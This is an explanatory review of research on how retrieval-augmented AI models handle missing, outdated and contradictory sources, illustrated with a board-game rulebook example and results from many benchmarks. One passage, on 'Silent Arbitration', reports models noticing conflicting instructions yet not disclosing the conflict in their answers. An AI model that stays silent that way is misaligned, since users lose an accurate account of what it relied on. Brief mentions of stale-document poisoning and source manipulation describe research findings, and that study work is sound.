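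When only rule 1.1 is missing, the model can still guess that the specific rule prevails, which would be correct in this series. The same guess could be wrong in a series like Compass Games', where a newer series rule overrides an older game rule. The dangerous share would then rise from 18% to about 61%.

Real searches are unlikely to be independent, because keeping more passages raises the chance of finding each of the three rules, and a badly worded question lowers all three chances. With the same individual chances, a search could find all three rules in anywhere from 10% to 40% of cases. The upper limit is the chance of finding rule 1.1, because a search can't find the full set more often than it finds that rule. Improving the search for rule 1.1 would therefore help most. If the searches were independent, raising its chance from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the chance of finding all three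 to about 58%, while finding rule 9.2 every time would raise it only to 32%.

### Old versions that look like new ones

Similarity search has a different weakness when a notebook contains two editions of the same document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company changes a policy deadline from 30 days to 60, a question about the deadline is about equally similar to both versions. Including the word "now" in the question doesn't help much, because the old text was also written as a statement about the present.

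Ranking the current version first may not be enough. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested stored memories of 892 real facts that had changed, such as a player's team. Two ways of managing the memories returned the same top result for every test question. Yet when the results had no dates, answer accuracy differed between the two methods by 29.5 points with one reading model and 65.6 with another. Since the top results were identical, the difference must have come from the other results in the prompt.

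Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, found similar confusion in software manuals. They wrote 100 questions about 34 documents, many of them successive versions of the same text, and tested a standard RAG system that retrieved the five passages most similar to each question. Using DeepSeek-R1 70B, the system correctly answered 58% of all the questions and 55% of the 20 about the content of a particular version. One of these was about how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform. The search returned the right passage, but also passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, which misled the model.

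Ten of the questions were about changes that no document recorded, such as when a function disappeared. Standard RAG and a more elaborate graph-based search each got at most one right. To answer these questions, the reader has to notice that something is missing from the next version. A player who asks whether the second edition dropped a rule has the same problem.

In French tax law, successive versions of an article may differ by a single number. The standard corporate tax rate in Article 219 fell every year from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, but the provision was still called Article 219. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested eleven models on 209 questions whose answers depended on the date. When the search covered only the current law, it never found the applicable version, and the models averaged 2.7%. When it covered all versions and took the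 date into account, they averaged 98.3%.

The first score is low partly because the researchers chose questions that the current text doesn't answer. The second is more informative because it shows that the models could extract the right number almost every time once they had the right version. However, the search was easier than usual because 84% of the questions included the article number.

Web search is not a dependable substitute for keeping the right edition. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, found that models with web search did much better on recent law than on older law, probably because search engines rank newer pages higher. Filtering the statutes by date retrieved the right provisions, but the models still struggled to combine provisions that had changed at different times, as a player would have to when using a second-edition series book,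 a first-edition game book and a later erratum.

### The cancer-staging test

*Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models* (Johno, Johno and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval and final answers separately in NotebookLM, since renamed Gemini Notebook. The researchers asked it to stage pancreatic cancers by classifying how far each had spread and whether surgeons could remove it. This is difficult because the Japanese guidelines use overlapping but different criteria for these judgements. Radiologists wrote scan findings for 100 fictional patients and uploaded 4,376 words of the guidelines. They ran the test in January 2025, when NotebookLM used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, and counted a case as correct only if every part of the classification was right.

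NotebookLM retrieved excerpts containing all the necessary information in 92 cases, but it staged only 70 of those (about 76%) correctly. In the other eight cases, the excerpts were missing something, and it got the affected part wrong every time. In case 59, for example, they lacked the definition of a resectable tumour, one that surgeons can remove.

Case 48 shows how a model can fail even with the right text. The tumour had blocked the splenic vein, which belongs to the portal venous system but is not the portal vein itself. The guidelines' limits on surgery concerned the portal vein. NotebookLM retrieved the relevant definitions but treated the splenic vein as the portal vein, so it classified a resectable tumour as borderline.

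The researchers also pasted the full guidelines into a prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash without NotebookLM. The model staged 38 cases correctly with the guidelines and 35 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. It appears to have done far better with selected excerpts than with the whole text.

The comparison has some weaknesses. In one published case, NotebookLM worked through each step in writing while Gemini on its own gave only its final classifications, so part of the advantage may have come from the written reasoning. It is also unclear how much of the guidelines NotebookLM gave the model. In a preprint with the same title, Johno, Johno and colleagues (2025) report that the excerpts in three cases amounted to about 16%, 19% and 22% of the text. But these are the excerpts NotebookLM displayed, and an older Google help page described it as searching the sources first only when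 they exceeded the context window. A text of 4,376 words would fit easily. The 92% may therefore measure how completely NotebookLM cited the guidelines, not what the model received. Johno and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace where errors arose in the process, because Google does not publish the settings.

In a related study, *Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging*, retrieval with open-source software raised accuracy on the main staging categories from 61% to 90% for GPT-4o mini and from 59% to 87% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. With retrieval, the models tended to make fewer mistakes counting the affected lymph nodes. But there was no clear reduction in cases where they counted the nodes correctly and still chose the wrong category.

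### What whole documents cure

Putting both rulebooks in the prompt fixes the missing passage and the lost heading. In the made-up calculation, the chance that the prompt contains all three rules rises from 29% to 100%.

The model still has to pick out the passages that matter, and its success may depend partly on where they are in the prompt. In the board-game benchmark LudoBench, having the rulebook as text helped models only a little. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) reports a similarly disappointing result with the *Bluebook*, a manual of American legal citation with many detailed rules. The researchers gave a leading model the applicable parts of the manual, on the theory that this should nearly solve the problem of correct citation. Even with the rules in the prompt, the model did not reliably follow them. It also had to identify which rules governed the citation, combine them into a procedure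 and carry it out exactly.

The near-perfect scores on French tax law don't contradict this, because those questions mostly required a single number from a single article. The supply question is harder than those but much easier than a legal citation question, so whole-document prompting should work well for it with a current model. Whole-document prompting would be less dependable for a question that involves a dozen rules.

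A prompt that contains whole documents also contains their faults. The model is certain to receive both editions if the notebook has two, and it still won't have an erratum that the player never uploaded. However complete the prompt is, the model also still has what it learned from other texts in training.

### When the model answers from memory

Suppose an earlier edition of the series eliminated unsupplied units outright, and players discussed that rule online for years. The model may have learned it in training. If the search misses rule 9.2, the model can answer from the older rule instead. If the search finds rule 9.2, the retrieved text conflicts with what the model learned in training, which is known as a context-memory conflict.

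Early experiments suggested that models often answered from memory even when a document contradicted them. Researchers altered documents to contradict something true, for instance by replacing Saint Peter at the gates of heaven with the fashion designer Mary Quant. On one set of news questions, models kept their remembered answer in up to 75% of cases. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, considered this setup unrealistic. They took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and supplied genuine documents with the right answer. Three open models of the time kept their wrong answer in at most 6.2% of cases on any of six question sets.

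The models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if it also appeared somewhere in the document. For example, when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model's initial answer was Beyoncé. The document named Coldplay as the headliner but mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. On one question set, even adding the wrong answer to the document after the words "Unrelated text" raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%.

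An override can easily create this condition. The model is more likely to remember the general rule, which is also in the series book, so "one step" is both the familiar answer and an answer that the prompt contains. The experiment did not include rulebooks, but its results suggest that memory would do the most harm on winter turns.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each of six models would answer from memory, then gave it passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a witch's dance party. When told to answer only from the passage, all six models were less accurate if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of December 2025, had the largest drop in accuracy, about 31 points from the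 agreeing passages to the absurd ones.

GPT-5.2 also failed to fully follow the opposite instruction. Told to ignore the passage and rely on memory, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory but only 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. An instruction to use only the sources therefore makes a model rely on them more but doesn't stop it from using memory. Conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, so an assistant might quote rule 3.4 correctly and still give the loss it remembers.

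Several other factors affect whether a model follows the text or its memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked about the same fact. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Seventeen of the models also relied more on memory when the question was about a better-known country, although this effect vanished in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text. Rewording the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points according to the abstract, or up to 95 according to the results section.

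The figures won't carry over to a product like Gemini Notebook, because these models have at most 32 billion parameters and the tests used one-line falsehoods rather than a rulebook. The sensitivity to wording is still a reason for caution, because an assistant that answers correctly once may not prefer the rulebook when a player words the same question differently.

Following the document can also be a mistake, because what the model learned in training may be more current. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then supplied a text based on the old guidance. The text overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even with no instruction to trust it.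 When the models were told to follow the document, these shares rose to 66% and 75%.

Even a model with a stronger memory was misled by outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but one outdated text made it change 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Kortukov and colleagues found that models readily correct a wrong memory when given a genuine document, and the same readiness lets an outdated document replace a correct answer. Source-grounded assistants are especially exposed to this problem because their instructions are much like the one that doubled the error rate.

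In a further test, Ahmed and colleagues kept 50 old texts unchanged and varied only whether the prompt set the answer date before or after the guidance changed. The four models they tested adjusted their answers only slightly. When the prompt also included the date the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. A rulebook seldom includes such a date, because its publisher can't know when the next edition will appear. A player who uploads only the first edition will therefore probably get first-edition rulings, even from a model that knows the second.

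## Does the model notice that two passages contradict each other?

Even if the search puts rules 9.2 and 3.4 in the prompt, the model still has to notice that they give different losses for a winter turn, because otherwise it has no reason to apply rule 1.1.

Researchers have tested this ability in three ways. Some give a model a few passages and ask whether they conflict. Others ask an ordinary question and check whether the answer mentions the conflict, which is closer to what happens when a player asks how many steps a unit loses. A few ask the model to find every contradiction in a large collection of documents. Models do best when asked directly whether passages conflict, so a high score on that test doesn't mean that an assistant will warn its user about a conflict.

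### Asking whether documents conflict

A RAG system could use a second model to check the retrieved documents for contradictions before the first one answers. Three Amazon researchers, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested four models in this role. They took documents from HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers draw on several texts, and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet write three kinds of contradiction:

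- Self-contradiction: Claude picked a sentence, wrote its opposite and continued it into a paragraph, which the researchers added to the same document.
- Pair contradiction: Claude wrote an opposing paragraph in the same way, but the researchers added it as a separate document.
- Conditional contradiction: Claude wrote three short documents, of which the first two are compatible until the third rules out that both are true.

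Of the 1,867 sets of documents, 700 had no planted contradiction. The models read each set whole and answered yes or no when asked whether it contained conflicting information. They were not given documents two at a time because the time and computation needed grow quickly with the number of documents (20 documents make 190 pairs). Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the planted contradictions that it reported.

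| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, plain | 90.1% | 29.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, "think step by step" | 95.1% | 56.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 91.6% | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, "think step by step" | 98.7% | 19.8% | 49.7% |

When these models reported a contradiction, they were nearly always right, but they missed a great many. Telling them to think step by step almost doubled Sonnet's recall but cut Llama's by more than half, so it doesn't reliably help. With the plain prompt, the two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, found less than 4% of the contradictions. Only two of the eight combinations of model and prompt were more accurate than a program that always answered "yes", which would have scored 62.5% because that share of the sets contained a contradiction.

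Pair contradictions were the easiest to detect. Llama 3.3 70B detected 89% of them with the plain prompt, while no model detected more than 46% of the self-contradictions. If the same holds for rulebooks, a model is more likely to miss a contradiction between two pages of the series book than one between the series book and the game book. Distance between the conflicting documents did little to hurt detection. With the plain prompt, Sonnet did 18.8 points better when they were far apart, though the difference almost disappeared when it reasoned step by step.

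People miss contradictions too. Two annotators checked 140 of the planted contradictions and recognised 84 of the 100 that were within a single document or between two. They missed one in a basketball player's biography, where one sentence says he was among his league's top five all-time scorers as of a certain date and the next sentence denies it.

They recognised only 17 of the 40 conditional contradictions, but the test may be at fault. The researchers' instructions to Claude included a sample contradiction in which the Smith family always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, enjoys skiing every winter, and takes only one vacation a year. These statements can all be true, because the Smiths could ski near home. If many of the generated examples were as loose as this one, some of the conditional contradictions counted as missed weren't contradictions.

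Newer models can do much better when someone asks them directly. *VISTA* (2025), which presents a method for checking statements in a conversation, reports a test on 250 dialogues that contain a contradiction and 250 that don't. GPT-5, asked simply to judge them, reached an F1 of 89.1%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one figure,

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The same test shows how much context matters. "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" might be about two brothers, and only the rest of the conversation shows that there is one. When the VISTA method took that context into account, its F1 with GPT-5 rose by 61 points. In a RAG prompt, missing context can also have the opposite effect and make a rule cut off from its heading seem to contradict another.

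### Noticing a conflict while answering

In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) used real contradictions from Wikipedia to test models on questions that don't ask whether the sources agree. They started from the tags that Wikipedia's editors attach to inconsistent articles, discarded those that didn't hold up, and wrote 253 questions, each with two passages that lead to different answers. The passages in one pair differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. In another pair, about the sinking of the *Lusitania*, one passage gives the number of survivors, and the other implies a different number by giving 1,195 deaths among 1,959 people aboard.

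Both passages in a pair come from the same encyclopedia, and Hou and colleagues treated them as equally trustworthy. An answer therefore counted as correct only if it gave both versions, made clear that they conflict and didn't prefer either. People graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. When the prompt only told the models to answer from the passages, between 2% and 10% of the answers were correct. Most of the incorrect answers gave one version and ignored the other. Adding an instruction to consider conflicting information raised Llama 3 70B's share of correct answers from 10% to 44%, but GPT-4's only from 6% to 10%.

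When the researchers told GPT-4 to look for contradictions, however, it found these conflicts and explained them reasonably in about 88% of cases. Its low score for answers therefore has less to do with its ability to compare passages than with whether it does so unasked and reports the result.

The 88% also calls for caution because, when Hou and colleagues edited the passages to remove the conflicts and asked again, GPT-4 confirmed that there was none in only 44% of cases and made up a conflict in the rest. The Amazon researchers saw the opposite, with models seldom reporting a contradiction that wasn't there. The two studies used different models and worded their questions differently. A request to identify contradictions may suggest that some exist, unlike a yes-or-no question.

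These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the problem of unreported conflicts outlived them. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, took questions in Chinese from the logs of company systems, in fields such as energy, medicine and law, and gave 13 models from 2025 the retrieved documents. In 309 cases the documents contradicted each other. The models recognised the conflict in the following shares of cases:

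| Model | Conflicts recognised |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% |

The researchers created 282 of the 309 conflicts, but the models did about equally well on the 27 that occurred naturally. Extra reasoning before the answer seems to help, since DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.1, which doesn't. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, since Claude Opus 4.5 also reasoned first and scored lower than V3.1.

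The prompts were also unusually demanding, with about eight requirements each on matters such as role, format and tone, which may have made the models less likely to notice the conflict. Some prompts included rules for handling evidence, such as what to do about contradictions or missing information, and all 13 models recognised conflicts significantly more often in those cases. Miao and colleagues didn't assign the rules at random, so the cases that had them may have been easier in other ways. Without such rules, the models recognised conflicts even less often than the table shows.

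Models are less likely to mention a contradiction when the question calls for a short answer. In an experiment reported in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers hid two conflicting facts in a longer text and asked for only a person's full name. Even in texts of about 1,000 words, nearly every answer gave one name without mentioning the other. When the researchers stopped asking for only the name, the models pointed out more conflicts but still left the large majority unmentioned. Someone who asks "How many steps does an unsupplied unit lose?" also seems to want a single number.

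An answer that doesn't mention a conflict can mean that the model didn't notice it, or that it noticed and kept to one version. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) separates these possibilities, though for conflicting instructions rather than documents. Its prompts told models to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked whether both could be satisfied, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses. When doing an ordinary task under the same instructions, they acknowledged it in only 22%, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, so at least that model mostly failed to disclose the conflict rather than to notice it. The same may be true of documents, where a model can register a conflict internally and still leave it out of its answer.

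The result is the same for the player in both cases. Contradictory sources aren't rare, at least on the open web. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites an earlier finding that searches return contradictory evidence for a quarter of general-knowledge questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

### Why clashing numbers are easier than conflicts that need inference

"Three monks know the recipe" and "two monks know the recipe" differ only in the number, so a model has to compare just one word. In the *Lusitania* example, one of the numbers to compare isn't in the text. The model has to realise that subtracting the deaths from the people aboard gives the number of survivors, do the subtraction, and compare the result with the other passage. It can go wrong at each step, and nothing in the wording indicates that it should subtract.

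The results of Hou and colleagues fit this explanation. Instructing Llama 3 70B to consider conflicts raised its correct answers from 13% to 60% on explicit conflicts but only from 6% to 18% on implicit ones. Models make similar errors in conversation. According to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), they often treat a message as a normal continuation when it implicitly conflicts with what the user said earlier.

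Rulebooks can also contain such conflicts. Suppose the game book says that infantry units have two steps, and a scenario note says that infantry can survive two winter turns without supply. Under rule 3.4, an unsupplied unit loses two steps in a winter turn, so the infantry would be eliminated after one. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot.

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing direct and indirect conflicts. The researchers took small groups of linked facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Moscow – contains – Staroye Kryukovo district". They then had OpenAI's o3-mini write facts that contradict one of the facts in each group. In a direct (single-hop) conflict, one altered fact contradicts the original. In an indirect (multi-hop) conflict, the contradiction appears only when the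 reader follows a chain of two or three facts. The researchers removed poor examples, and another model turned the original and altered groups into paragraphs. The benchmark contains 1,080 pairs of passages, with one to four conflicts each.

In one example of an indirect contradiction, the first passage says that Moscow contains the Staroye Kryukovo district. The second says that Moscow borders Odintsovo and that Odintsovo contains the district. No sentence in the second passage denies the first, so the reader has to infer that a district inside a neighbouring place is not in Moscow.

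Lee and colleagues asked five models whether the passages conflicted and, if so, which sentences were responsible. A model got credit for locating the conflict only if it identified every conflicting place. For pairs with a single conflict, the scores were:

| Model | Detected, direct | Detected, indirect | Located, direct | Located, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 70.7% | 78.9% | 54.7% |
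| o1 | 87.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8% | 41.0% | 48.1% | 33.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.7% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 12.6% |

All five did worse on indirect conflicts. The surprise is o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which was best on direct conflicts and fell by 51 points on indirect ones. Lee and colleagues found that it often answered "no conflict" when the case was ambiguous. In this benchmark such caution can only cost points, because every pair contains a conflict. A program that always answered "conflict" would detect 100%, so the detection scores can't show how many false alarms a model would raise. The location scores are more informative, since a model can't earn them by being suspicious of everything. (Llama's scores are also less solid than the others, because it failed to respond in 47% of its runs.)

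When a pair contained more conflicts, the models were more likely to detect a problem but less likely to find every conflict. With four direct conflicts, they detected a problem in 88% of cases on average and located every conflict in 42%. A model that warns about one conflict between two rulebooks may therefore have missed others. In a small trial, three people who each read 20 of the pairs detected 92.5% of the conflicts and fully located 83.3%.

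Asking models for the conflicting sentences and a reason, instead of a plain yes or no, improved detection by up to 39%. Models were also slightly better at detecting conflicts about facts they had learned in training, but that advantage doesn't apply to the rulebook of a game released afterward.

Lee and colleagues also tested their five models on 103 pairs of passages from *WikiContradict*. GPT-4o-mini detected 83% of the conflicts and o1 detected 75%. When asked directly whether two passages conflict, these later models did no better than GPT-4 had, although the two teams used different prompts and scoring.

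### Finding every contradiction in a collection

A player might upload both rulebooks and ask the assistant to list all the contradictions between them. This is much harder than judging one pair, mainly because there are so many pairs. A collection of n passages contains

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, so 200 passages make 19,900. Suppose that 20 of these pairs truly conflict, and that a detector is right 90% of the time, both on pairs that conflict and on pairs that don't. It finds 0.9 × 20 = 18 of the real conflicts. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 19,880 pairs, which is 1,988. Of its 2,006 reports, 18 are real, or about 0.9%.

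The detector is reasonably good, but real conflicts are so rare that even with a small error rate on harmless pairs, false alarms far outnumber them. For half of its reports to be correct, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on fewer than one in a thousand harmless pairs.

Claude 3 Sonnet's 95% precision in the Amazon study depends on the fact that most of the test sets contained a contradiction. Its precision and recall imply that it raised false alarms on about 5% of the sets that had none. If it judged the 19,900 pairs with the same error rates, it would find about 11 real conflicts and raise nearly 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the conflicts it reported would be real.

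Sorting the passages by topic first helps a good deal, because the detector then compares only passages on the same topic. Suppose the 200 passages fall into 20 topics of ten, and all the real conflicts are within topics. Each topic has 45 pairs, so the detector checks 900 pairs instead of 19,900.

| Pairs checked | Error rate on harmless pairs | Real conflicts found | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
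|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,900 | 10% | 18 | 1,988 | 0.9% |
| All 19,900 | 1% | 18 | 199 | 8% |
| 900 within topics | 10% | 18 | 88 | 17% |
| 900 within topics | 1% | 18 | 9 | 67% |

In practice the gain would be smaller. Sorting can separate passages that belong together, for instance by filing rule 3.4 under weather and rule 9.2 under supply, so the detector never compares them. Sorting also removes the easy pairs. Hardly any model would report a conflict between a supply rule and a paragraph about setting up the map, but two rules about supply are easy to mistake for a contradiction. GPT-4 wrongly reported a conflict in 56% of the edited Wikipedia pairs, which were about the same subject. At that rate the 900 pairs would yield 493 false alarms, and only 3.5% of the reported conflicts would be real.

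Conflicts among three statements, like the one about infantry in winter, are worse still. The 200 passages contain over 1.3 million groups of three.

When a player asks for all contradictions, a chat assistant reads whatever is in the prompt and writes a list, probably a short one, rather than carrying out thousands of comparisons. A short list keeps false alarms few enough for the player to check, but it doesn't show how many contradictions were missed. If the assistant searches the notebook first, "find all contradictions" is a poor query because it doesn't resemble any particular rule, so two conflicting rules may never be in the prompt together.

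Lists of contradictions are incomplete even when they cover a single document. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several models with a human reviewer of research papers on cancer-causing microbes. The reviewer had identified contradictions in 13 instances. The models matched the reviewer in one of them, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the reviewer had missed, but it fabricated or misread two others. A short or empty list from a person or a model is therefore poor evidence that the text is consistent.

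The largest test on a real collection comes from Stanford. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact at a time and searches Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. This is a form of filtering by topic, since CLAIRE compares each fact only with related passages. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of these as real inconsistencies. About half its reports were therefore right, a far higher share than in the unfiltered calculation. The 23 cases also imply that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it, though nobody knows how many more CLAIRE missed.

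To build a test set, Semnani and colleagues extracted 89,300 facts from important articles, then used a simple search and a language model to discard those with no sign of a contradiction. This left 1,880 facts, or 955 after they removed those that didn't match their source text. People judged 35% of the 955 to be inconsistent. On the part of this set reserved for testing, the best automatic system, CLAIRE with GPT-4o, scored an AUROC of 75.1%. This means it would rate a random inconsistent fact as more suspicious than a random consistent one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing.

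Numbers accounted for 55% of the inconsistencies, and many were off by only one, often in a date. Just 2.7% were logical conflicts that needed inference to spot. Such indirect conflicts may be more common than that, because people found the inconsistencies with the help of a system that probably misses many indirect ones.

Many false alarms came from confusing two people or things with the same name. The system also wrongly flagged rounded figures, statements about different periods, and differences between what two people believe. With rules for different seasons, confusing periods is the most likely mistake. Even a correct list of clashes between the series book and the game book would include every deliberate override. The player would still have to work out why the passages differ, which is a separate task from detecting the difference.

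Semnani and colleagues designed CLAIRE to show people possible inconsistencies along with the evidence and let them decide. They tested it with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, who each spent half an hour checking one article with CLAIRE and half an hour checking another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE in the same amount of time.

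## Which answer does the assistant give when the passages conflict?

If the prompt contains both series rule 9.2 and game rule 3.4, a model that detects the difference between them can still answer "one step", "two steps", "the books disagree" or "one step, or two in winter". Researchers disagree about what makes a good answer in such cases, and each benchmark rewards the kind its designers prefer.

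### What counts as a good answer?

One view is that a question with a single right answer should get that answer. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues asked people to pick the correct answer to unambiguous questions for which Google Search returned conflicting texts. Giving one answer works well when a source is plainly wrong. If one web page misprints the release date of a television season, an answer with both dates presents the misprint as possibly correct and leaves the reader to check. A player who asks about a rule in the middle of a game also wants one ruling rather than a list of possible ones. But the assistant needs a sound reason for its choice, and if it doesn't mention the other passage, the reader can't tell whether it had one.

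Others want the assistant to report every answer in the sources and leave the choice to the reader. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) builds this into its scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini splits a response into its distinct answers and lists which pairs of them conflict. The response earns credit for the answers it covers and, separately, for the conflicts:

conflict recall = conflicts in the sources that the response captures ÷ all conflicts in the sources

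conflict precision = conflicts in the response that are also in the sources ÷ all conflicts in the response

An assistant often has no basis for ranking its sources, as when two passages from the same encyclopedia disagree about how many monks know a recipe. If it chooses one without mentioning the conflict, its choice is also open to manipulation. Triedman and Shmatikov asked nine models to take a side on 107 contentious American issues, such as school uniforms and drone warfare. When the prompt contained no arguments, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. When given arguments from authoritative sources, all the models changed their stance on many issues. Anthropic's Claude models declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of cases, but refusals became much rarer once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones.

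Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that anyone who controls an authoritative source, or its place in the search ranking, can influence what users read. An answer that reports both sides makes this influence easier to notice. Their prompts forced the models to choose, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would otherwise have picked a side.

A third view is that the right response depends on the kind of conflict. Cattan and colleagues take this position, as does *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which labels each of its conflict questions by whether a responsible assistant should answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain. For example, an assistant can use a date to settle whether 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage, but it shouldn't settle by itself whether fasting helps people with diabetes. The objection is that the assistant must first identify the kind of conflict,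 and it may get this wrong. It might present a misprint as one of two legitimate opinions, or omit one side of a real dispute because it mistook that side for outdated information.

The supply question favours this third view, because the right answer is neither a single number nor "one book says one and the other says two". But when the assistant can't tell what kind of conflict it is dealing with, reporting both passages seems safer, because a reader can ignore an unnecessary alternative but can't recover one that the answer leaves out.

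### How models answer from real search results

CONFLICTS tests the third view. Each of its 458 questions comes with an average of 9.2 search results. Cattan and colleagues gave the models the title, address, snippet and most relevant passage of each result, along with its date if available, and asked for a citation in every sentence. They then scored three things:

- Grounding: the share of factual sentences that the search results support.
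- Answer recall: whether the response contains the right answer, for the 228 questions that have one.
- Expected behaviour: whether the response handles the conflict in the way its type requires.

A response can contain the right answer and cite real sources but still mishandle a conflict between them. One answer about *Prison Break* said that the fifth season premiered on 4 April 2017 and that "the season was released on May 30, 2017". The first date was right and the cited pages were real, but the answer tried to reconcile a correct page with a mistaken one. Another response, about how many people have visited the International Space Station, gave 258 as of May 2022, then added that other sources reported over 260, as if the figures conflicted. A better response gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified 258 as an older figure.

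The researchers compared four prompts. The plain one contained only the question, the search results and the request for citations. In the pipeline, the model first named the type of conflict and then wrote its answer with that type in the prompt. The taxonomy-aware prompt described all the types and asked for the type and the answer together. The oracle prompt gave the type that the human annotators had chosen, which a real assistant wouldn't have, so it shows how well a model could answer if it never misjudged the type. These are the shares of responses that behaved as expected:

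| Model | Plain | Pipeline | Taxonomy-aware | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 74.9% | 70.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 75.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 68.3% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 89.3% |

With the plain prompt, 59% to 68% of responses showed the expected behavior. But 87% to 92% contained the right answer, and the search results supported 90.5% to 98.5% of the factual sentences, so a user who checked only the citations would have noticed little wrong.

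On average, the pipeline raised the behaviour score by 9 points and the oracle raised it by 24. According to the published scores, the taxonomy-aware prompt raised it by almost 7 points, though the paper's text gives 5.5. The gap between the pipeline and the oracle suggests that models can write a suitable answer but often misjudge the type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the type most accurately, at 65.3%, while Qwen 2.5 72B reached 53.1%. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

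Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether each response behaved as expected. Its verdicts were 89% accurate on 100 examples that people had also judged, which is good, but it was grading its own responses and those of closely related models. This matters more when comparing models than when comparing prompts.

### Where the better prompts help, and where they hurt

The averages hide large differences between types of conflict. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, Cattan and colleagues broke the behaviour score down by type, combining outdated information with misinformation because both require choosing one answer:

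| Type | Plain | Pipeline | Taxonomy-aware | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| One source outdated or wrong | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Complementary answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 90.1% |

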